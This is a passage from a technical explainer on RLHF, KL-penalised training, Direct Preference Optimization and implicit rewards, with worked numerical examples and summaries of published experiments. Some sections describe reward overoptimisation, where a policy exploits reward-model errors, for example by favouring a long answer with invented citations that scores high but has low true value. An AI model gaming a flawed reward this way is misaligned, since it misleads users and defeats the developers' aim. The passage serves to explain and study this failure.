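# Implicit Rewards, Human Preference Data and the Limits of KL Regularisation in Aligning Language Models

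## How human preferences are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it gives responses people prefer. The model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but cannot reliably answer a question. In RLHF, which follows this initial training, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. It is still widely used, though Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one stage in a longer sequence of adjustments after the initial training.

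The method of training language models on human preferences goes back to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out a version with three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good human-written answers. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and finally train the language model against that reward model.

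The policy, written π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the start of the last stage of training.

### From a choice to a score

Take one prompt: does bread keep longer in the fridge? Response A is two sentences long and says that bread goes stale faster in the cold, although mould grows more slowly, so it is better to freeze what you won't eat soon. Response B is friendly, three times as long, and recommends the fridge. (The figures for this example are illustrative.)

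An annotator reads two responses, A and B, and picks A. Thousands of such choices make up the preference data. Annotators usually work from written instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for instance, had them judge summaries along four axes of quality. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the chosen response is, but Lambert notes that developers often reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. The chosen response may still be wrong, because annotators pick the less bad one when both are wrong.

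Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare texts rather than score them because, in early experiments, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed less often with the contractors who labelled the data, 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks.

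So a formula for choices has to allow that the same pair could go either way. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is σ(1), about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

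The scores come from the explicit reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response in place of a prediction about the next token. Developers fit it by minimising, over all the recorded choices, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the scores above and A chosen, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and fitting would raise A's score and lower B's. By Lambert's count, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions.

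Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. This is necessary during training because the policy produces far more text than anyone could read, so most of the scores that shape the policy are extrapolations.

### Training the policy under a penalty

If the policy were adjusted only to maximise its average reward, it would always give the response with the highest score. Between A and B, it would give A every time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states more generally that the optimal policy is degenerate without a penalty on KL divergence. The response it settles on may also score highest because of a mistake in the reward model.

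KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a policy and its reference it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives each half the time. A policy that gives A 80% of the time has a divergence from the reference of 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4. With natural logarithms, this is 0.19 nats. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

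If we draw N responses from a model and keep the one the reward model scores highest, the divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. This is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 responses and 3.2 nats for the best of 64. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to a target of 8 nats in one experiment.

KL divergence penalises a model much more for adopting responses that were rare under the reference policy than for dropping common ones. Dropping a response that the reference policy produces half the time adds 0.69 nats, whereas giving a response half the time when the reference policy would give it once in a million adds about 6.2 nats.

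Putting the two parts together gives the penalised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Take β = 0.5. The reference policy has an average reward of 1.00 and pays no penalty. Always giving A raises the reward to 1.50 but costs 0.35, for a net 1.15. The best policy sits in between: it gives A about 88% of the time and nets 1.22. Raise β to 2 and the best share of A drops to 62%. Lower it to 0.1 and the policy gives A almost without exception.

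Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so implementations estimate the KL penalty from the text the policy generates. At each token, they take the log of the probability under the policy, subtract the log of the probability under the reference policy, and multiply by β. They usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β continually during training to keep the divergence near a target.

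The researchers took the idea of a KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, and gave three reasons for using it. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, and it stops the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. The third reason applied to their experiments on style, where annotators judged only whether a passage was, say, cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty rather than the reward to keep it coherent and on topic. They wrote that without the penalty, optimising a sentiment score would produce incoherent text.

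Later accounts put more weight on errors in the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added a penalty at each token to reduce overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says such a penalty is meant to preserve what the reference policy already knows and to discourage the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

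According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty as of 2026. Many recent models for maths and other reasoning tasks drop it. Their training runs are long, and their rewards often come from checking an answer rather than predicting an annotator's preferences, which leaves the model less to exploit. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites work in which a carefully designed penalty improved both reasoning and training stability.

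### Where the reward goes wrong

The case for the penalty rests largely on the reward being wrong somewhere, so it helps to have a way of writing the error down. Following Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, let

r = V + X,

where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward error. A reward is misspecified when X is not zero. (Strictly, an X that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, since only differences in score affect the policy.) Kwa and colleagues hold that the reward in RLHF is always somewhat misspecified, and they name insufficient data and human biases among the causes. It is useful to separate three sources of X, because they call for different remedies.

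A reward model's accuracy depends on how many comparisons it is trained on and which responses they cover. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy in training can drift away from the responses that people labelled and into a region where the reward model is inaccurate. Collecting new labels during training helps with this. On one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest output, and annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's text. On the simpler style tasks, the extra labels made little difference.

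More data of the same kind won't help if the labels do not express what people want. Ziegler and colleagues also had this problem. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred these summaries even to ones people had written. The researchers suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly learns the annotators' shortcut as well as their preferences. In the bread example, an annotator in a hurry might take B's length as a sign of thoroughness and pick B, even though, on reflection, he would prefer the right answer.

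The last source is the merging of people who want different things. If six in ten annotators want a short answer and four in ten want a long one, and all are quite sure, the Bradley–Terry model fits their pooled choices with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. This represents a mild preference for brevity, which none of the annotators has. Lambert describes the general problem as squeezing many dimensions of preference into a single scalar. The problem also affects the definition of X, because V has no settled value until someone specifies whose utility it is or how to combine several people's utilities.

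### Three stand-ins for what people want

By the end of training, three things could stand for "what people want". The first is the human judgments, such as the record that one annotator picked A over B. The second is the explicit reward model, which is trained on those judgments to score any response. The third is the trained policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), the reward under which that policy would exactly maximise the penalised objective.

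The explicit reward, the policy's implicit reward and the annotator's preference can disagree. In the example, the explicit reward model scores A higher than B by 1. A policy that reached the optimum at β = 0.5 would imply the same gap. If training stopped early, when the policy gave A a probability of 80%, the implied gap would be only 0.69. The annotator's click records only which response they preferred, not by how much.

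Cost is a reason for developers to train on scores from an existing policy rather than on human judgments. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks. A trained policy and its reference model can score a new response for the cost of running both models. Whether these scores can adequately replace human judgments depends on what information was lost between the annotator's judgments and the trained policy.

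Human judgments, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward also reflect different people's preferences. Each judgment comes from one annotator, often a paid professional following someone else's instructions. The explicit reward model combines many annotators' judgments into one score. The implicit reward reflects that combination if the policy was trained on it, along with any gaps left by training.

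Then there is the question of whether the penalty contains the error. Add a third response to the bread example. C is a long answer with invented citations, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand times, with A and B sharing the rest equally. Its true utility is −1, but no annotator ever compared anything like it, and the reward model scores it at 4. So X is 5 for C, and we can let it be zero for A and B. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives:

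| Policy | Share of C | Average reward r | Average utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 2% | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 21% | 1.92 | 0.89 |
| Best policy at β = 0.25 | 98% | 3.94 | −0.94 |

At β = 1 the penalty works as intended, and people end up better off than they were with the reference policy. At β = 0.25 the reward has nearly quadrupled and almost every answer is C. A developer who sees only the reward column cannot tell which row is better for people. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward but does not correct the reward. How much the penalty protects against a bad reward depends on how large X can get and how rarely the reference policy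 produces responses where X is large.

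## The reward implied by a model's own probabilities

The rule that gave the best policies in the bread example follows from the penalised objective in a few lines. Inverting the rule gives a reward for any policy, including one that nobody trained on a reward.

### The best policy under the penalty

Fix a prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The penalised objective for a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

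Now define a candidate for the optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. The proof holds only if Z is finite and the policy and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) specifies the second condition. If the reference policy gives a response zero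 probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward.

If three possible responses have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, then Z is 2.154 and log Z is 0.77. The worked numbers in this section are original calculations for illustration, not results from a study.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref × e^r | π* | log(π*/π_ref) | r − log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
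| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.77 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.23 | 0.77 |

The third response has the highest reward, but the optimal policy gives the second slightly more often because the reference policy gives it three times as often as the third. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.297 nats, for a net value of 0.77. The reference policy itself has a net value of 0.50. Always giving the third response has a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, for a net value of −0.30.

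### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

The sixth column of the table is the implicit reward, β log(π*/π_ref). Each value is lower than the original reward r by β log Z, or 0.77. Because this shift is the same for every response, each response still scores exactly 1 more than the one before it.

The last column subtracts the penalty from the reward, and its entries are all the same. This quantity could also be called "the KL-penalised reward", and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as what the standard approach maximises. At the optimum, however, it cannot be used to rank responses, because it is equal for all of them. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, which forces r − β log(π/π_ref) to equal a single constant. If one response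 had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it from the other would improve the objective, so the policy would not yet be optimal.

The penalised value and the implicit reward always add up to r. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalised values are 0, 1 and 2 and the implicit rewards are all zero. As training proceeds, the differences between responses shrink in the penalised values and grow in the implicit rewards. Halfway through, the penalised values show which responses the policy still produces too rarely, and the implicit rewards show what it has learned so far.

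### Direct Preference Optimization

Recovering r from the two models would require Z, a sum over every possible response. Z isn't needed for preference data, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z is the same in both rewards, so it cancels.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this cancellation, takes the loss for fitting an explicit reward model and puts the implicit reward in its place:

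loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Computing the loss for a pair of responses requires the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference policy. Developers can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance. They adjust the policy directly to lower the loss, with no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training.

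In the three-response example, suppose an annotator chose the third response over the second. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability of that choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. At π*, the implicit rewards are 1.23 and 0.23, the predicted probability is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. An explicit reward model that scored the two responses 2 and 1 would have the same loss.

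Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger the more the implicit reward favours the rejected response, and close to zero when the chosen response already has a much higher reward. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method that did not scale its steps this way on a summarisation task, the model produced strings of repeated words.

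DPO fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the language model itself, so Lambert considers it a common misunderstanding that the method trains without a reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this approach loses no generality. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for any reward there is exactly one policy whose implicit reward has the same differences between responses to each prompt. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the data and the model are rich enough, DPO therefore ends at the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising it perfectly.

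Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO could train on the classifier itself. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people comparing the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Later comparisons have mostly favoured reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning did slightly better in several reports, but developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple.

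Lambert describes a weakness that follows from the loss. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Suppose both start at 20%, and the preferred response ends at 10% and the rejected one at 2%. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.69 and −2.30, the gap has grown from zero to 1.61, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18. The policy now gives the preferred response half as often. The 28 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to other responses, which the annotator may never have seen.

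### What counts as an implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that every language model defines an implicit reward through the log-probabilities it gives to responses. This definition does not refer to people or depend on how the model came to have those probabilities. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) finds an implicit reward in models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without using comparisons between answers.

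Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as the result of training any other model on some reward, even if the two share no history. They applied this to Llama and Gemma, model families from two different companies. Nobody trained Gemma into Llama, so the reward describes how the models differ rather than a goal anyone was training for.

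It also describes the difference awkwardly, because a log-ratio can be enormous for a response that neither model would ever give. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, more than five times that of the third response in the table. Christian and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The weighted score better identifies differences that show up in the models' behaviour, but it is no longer the reward for which the second model is optimal.

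A pair of models also determines the implicit reward only up to scale, which depends on the choice of β, because doubling both the reward and the KL coefficient leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The natural β for a policy from KL-penalised training is the one its developers used, but two unrelated models have no natural β, so the size of a gap in their implicit reward has no meaning on its own.

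DPO produces an implicit reward even when the preference labels are random, so the existence of such a reward proves little. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the labels come from ten flips of a fair coin, seven of which favour A. With β = 1, DPO fits these labels with a policy that gives A 70% of the time, and the implicit reward puts A ahead by log(7/3), or 0.85. This looks like a clear preference for A, although no one had a preference. The gap would shrink to zero as the number of flips grew, but ten flips split evenly only about a quarter of the time. The problem is worse with a single label per pair, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) observes more generally that moving away from the reference policy can lower DPO's loss for virtually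 any set of preference data.

At the other extreme, the reference policy already behaves well. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the reference policy's own implicit reward is still zero for every response, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference policy. DPO then adds the annotators' preferences to those already in the reference policy. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and the reference policy already gives A 73% of the time. DPO with β = 1 fits a reward gap of 1 on top of the existing odds, and the trained policy gives A 88% of the time. If the aim was to match the annotators' proportions, training has made the policy worse. Hu and colleagues prove more broadly that, under fairly mild assumptions, if DPO or a similar method improves a policy on prompts where the reference policy was poor, it must also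 move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy was already right.

Implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable either. In the worked example, the third response has a reward of 2 and an implicit reward of 1.23. If a second prompt has three responses that all have a reward of 5, the optimal policy for that prompt is the same as the reference policy, and every implicit reward is zero. Sorting the six responses by implicit reward would put the third response to the first prompt above all the responses to the second, although its reward is less than half of theirs. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that the prompt's constant cancels when we compare two responses to one prompt, while a method that learns from single responses has to estimate it separately. For the same reason, a developer who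 keeps only the training examples above some fixed implicit reward is partly selecting prompts on which the policy changed a lot.

When a model writes ordinary text, the token it chooses fully determines the next state, which is the old text plus that token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that the log-ratios of an optimal policy's individual tokens add up to the total reward minus a constant for the prompt. But an agent that runs a web search doesn't control what comes back. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the intermediate terms then fail to cancel, so the log-ratio no longer gives the exact reward. If the search returns an unusually useful page, the agent may do well for a reason that its probabilities don't reflect.

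### Why a policy's average implicit reward is never negative

Suppose a developer trains a policy, samples its responses and finds that their average implicit reward is positive. It would be natural to take this as a sign that training worked. However, the average could not have been negative. Over the policy's own responses it is

Σ_y π(y) β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the definition of KL divergence multiplied by β. To see that this is at least zero, use the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π_ref(y)/π(y) and averaging over the policy's responses gives

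−KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Σ_y π(y) [ π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 ] = 1 − 1 = 0.

So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The proof does not depend on the preference data, the reward model or the assumption that the policy is optimal, so it also holds for the coin-flip policy, whose average is 0.08.

In the three-response example, the average score is 0.297, which is the KL divergence calculated earlier. Individual responses can still have negative scores. The first scores −0.77, even though the policy produces it 28% of the time. A small sample might average below zero by chance.

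The implicit reward averaged over the reference policy's responses is instead −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero or negative, and −0.27 in the example. Any policy that differs from its reference therefore scores higher on average than the reference under its own implicit reward. If the responses in the training data came from the reference policy, their average implicit reward must fall below zero as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues links the choice of reference policy to a fall in implicit rewards during training.

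When the policy is optimal for r, the difference between the two averages equals the rise in average reward. Here the difference is 0.297 + 0.268, or about 0.56, and the average reward rose from 0.50 to 1.06. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) proves the closely related identity that the average reward at the optimum equals the log-partition term plus the KL term. But the gain is in whatever reward the policy is optimal for, which may not match people's true utilities. Suppose the labels had been entered backwards, so that training used rewards of 2, 1 and 0 while the true utilities remained 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy would then give the first response 83% of the time. Its average implicit reward on its own responses would be 0.13, which is 0.31 higher than the average on the reference policy's responses. Average true utility, however, would fall by 0.31, from 0.50 to 0.19.

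The average implicit reward grows with β times the distance the policy has moved, whatever the direction, so a higher average is not more reassuring. For the three trained policies in the earlier bread example, it rises from 0.14 at β = 1 to 0.59 at β = 0.5 and 1.66 at β = 0.25, while average utility falls from 1.19 to −0.94. Finding out whether people agree with an implicit reward requires comparing its rankings with judgments that people made independently of it.

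## Using the implicit reward in place of human judgments

A policy trained on preference data can score any pair of responses, including pairs that no annotator has seen. Developers could use those scores to label new training data, provided the scores agree closely enough with the labels people would have given. The usual test is to hold back some labelled pairs from training and measure how often the response annotators chose gets the higher score, against a baseline of 50% for random guessing.

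### Accuracy on held-out labels

Razin and colleagues trained the same language models twice, once as explicit reward models and once as implicit ones, on the same preference data and with the same loss. The two versions differ only in how they compute a score. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and takes a weighted sum of those numbers. An implicit reward model computes β log(π/π_ref) from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

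The main experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three random seeds each. They were trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences over general chat responses. Both versions learned to rank more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so any gap on new pairs comes from how they generalise. Both were tested on 200 pairs from each of seven sets. GPT-4.1 produced three of the sets by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback test responses or translating them into French or Spanish. Three others covered maths and code. The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

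| Test set | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On chat, the explicit reward model beat the implicit reward in every comparison on the original and paraphrased responses, across all models and seeds. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning, so bad paraphrasing doesn't explain the result.

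On maths and code, the implicit reward did as well or better. It was 22 points more accurate on one maths set and 8 points more accurate on code, even though neither version had trained on a dataset devoted to those subjects. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work.

They also repeated the experiment, training on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. Both versions scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which take a different form, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher, 74.0% to 60.4%. Both versions scored slightly below 50% on the chat data.

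Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. On the held-out chat pairs, the gap between the two responses' scores averaged 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit one. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that wider gaps make reinforcement learning easier.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

When a training step raises an explicit reward model's score for a chosen response, it also raises the scores of responses with similar hidden representations. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase's score usually rises too. The implicit reward, however, is computed from token probabilities, which must sum to one at each position. If training makes "yes" more likely after "the answer is", it makes alternatives such as "certainly" less likely. The implicit rewards of two responses with the same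 meaning can therefore move in opposite directions.

Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, in which every response is a single token and training cannot change the hidden representations. Training adjusts only the weights for tokens that appear in the training pairs. If neither "certainly" nor "nope" appears, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, so the implicit reward scores them equally. Its accuracy on new tokens therefore stays at 50%. An explicit reward model trained under the same conditions can rank the new tokens correctly if their representations are well organised.

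Ordinary training changes the hidden representations as well, so the researchers tested the idea on real models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four phrasings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in one of four others. Both types of reward model ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On new phrasings, such as "My response would be absolutely", the explicit reward models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. A developer who used those implicit rewards to label the new phrasings would have trained the model to disagree. A test with only eight fixed phrases is extreme, though, and accuracy dropped much less on UltraFeedback paraphrases.

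The researchers also checked two other differences between the reward types, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap did not close when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, or when they based the explicit reward on an average over the whole response rather than on its final representation.

Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 graphs, each with one valid cycle and one invalid route. On new graphs, the implicit reward picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time and the explicit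 reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid cycles when sampled once per graph, even for the graphs it had trained on.

A policy's implicit reward can rank a correct answer above a wrong one even when the policy almost never generates the correct answer, because the reward measures a change in probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts and the trained policy gives it once in 7 million. The log-ratio for that answer is about 5, while a wrong answer whose probability has not changed has a log-ratio of 0. The correct answer therefore gets the higher reward, although neither model would produce it in practice.

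In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the implicit reward more accurate on chat, in a setting closer to how developers would use it. They asked GPT-4o to pick the better response in each of 500 pairs written by Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference dataset as Zephyr and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs.

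A policy's implicit reward may be relatively accurate on the policy's own responses because they use wording that training has already shaped. But the sample probably also made the implicit reward look more accurate than it is. The researchers drew the pairs from a dataset they had built by taking the best and worst of 16 responses, as ranked by the same implicit reward with a correction for length. The two responses in such a pair have unusually different scores, and a scorer is more likely to rank a pair correctly when its scores are far apart.

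### The case for training on it

The argument for using implicit rewards as labels is that they come from human data, are easy to obtain, and extend that data to new prompts.

Human data is not always where the rewards came from. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, class UltraFeedback as synthetic rather than human-annotated, although Chen and colleagues describe the data they took from it as human preference data. If it is synthetic, the accuracies on UltraFeedback above measure agreement with another AI system's labels, not with people's. Where people did supply the labels, the implicit reward still includes whatever training added, such as a dependence on particular words. (Whether annotators' past choices authorise a developer to go on labelling in their name is a separate question.)

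Scoring responses with the implicit reward takes little compute. For each of roughly 10,000 prompts, Chen and colleagues generated 16 responses and scored them with two models they already had. However, an explicit reward model also takes little compute to run once it exists, so the implicit reward saves only the work of training one. Developers still have to check the scores. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the implicit reward was right 74% of the time after training on chat and 52% after training on maths. Few developers would have guessed this without labelled maths pairs to test it on.

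The policy can also score responses to any new prompt, but the accuracy of those scores depends on how well it generalises. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a limited test of this because their prompts came from the dataset used to train the starting models.

### Another round is equivalent to a smaller β

We can work out exactly what training on the implicit reward does under ideal conditions. The derivation and numbers here are original calculations, not results from a study.

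Let π₁ be the policy after one round of KL-penalised training on a reward r, so that π₁ is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). Its implicit reward is β log(π₁/π_ref). Now train again on that implicit reward, with the same β, using π₁ as both the starting point and the new reference policy. The rule for the best policy gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ × e^(log(π₁/π_ref)) = π₁² / π_ref.

Substituting for π₁ gives π₂ ∝ π_ref e^(2r/β), the policy that the first round would have produced with half the KL coefficient, so the second round only weakens the original penalty.

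In the earlier three-response example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, the first round gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the second gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The KL divergence from the original reference policy rises from 0.30 to 1.06 nats. If each later round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, t rounds are equivalent to a single round at β/t.

| Rounds in total | Equivalent β in a single round | Share of third response | Average reward r | KL from π_ref |
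|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 86% | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 95% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

If the second round instead kept the original reference policy for its penalty, the best policy would again be π₁. So the extra movement comes entirely from changing the reference policy.

Whether the movement helps depends on the original reward. In the bread example, where the reward model overrated invented citations, one round of self-training would move the policy from the one for β = 1 to the one for β = 0.5 and lower average utility from 1.19 to 0.89. Two more rounds would move it to the policy for β = 0.25 and lower average utility to −0.94. These rounds would undo a developer's initial choice of a safe β even if the developer changed no settings.

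Another round amplifies noise in the same way. The policy that DPO fitted to ten flips of a fair coin goes from giving A 70% of the time to giving it 84% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a round of training finds the exact optimum for the implicit reward. DPO would do this if the new labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, developers usually label the higher-scoring response as the winner every time, so with enough training the policy would move even further than calculated. Stopping early limits this movement.

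Labels computed from the policy, its reference and random sampling add no information about what people want to what the two models already contain. If people still prefer the resulting policy, the improvement must have another source. Further training may make up for a first round that stopped too early or used too large a β. Training on the policy's own responses may correct mistakes that are common in them but rare in the original dataset. What the policy learned on old prompts may carry over to new ones. A developer may also add information separately, such as a rule about length.

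### What happened when researchers tried it

Chen and colleagues call their method DICE. They began with Zephyr and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses from the current policy and used its implicit reward to select the chosen and rejected responses. They then ran DPO on these pairs with the current policy as the new reference, and repeated the process once.

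They added two refinements. Under the plain implicit reward, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, so they subtracted a penalty for each character and set its size to bring the average length difference close to zero. They also drew some of the training pairs from the original preference data, to keep the policy from relying entirely on its own labels.

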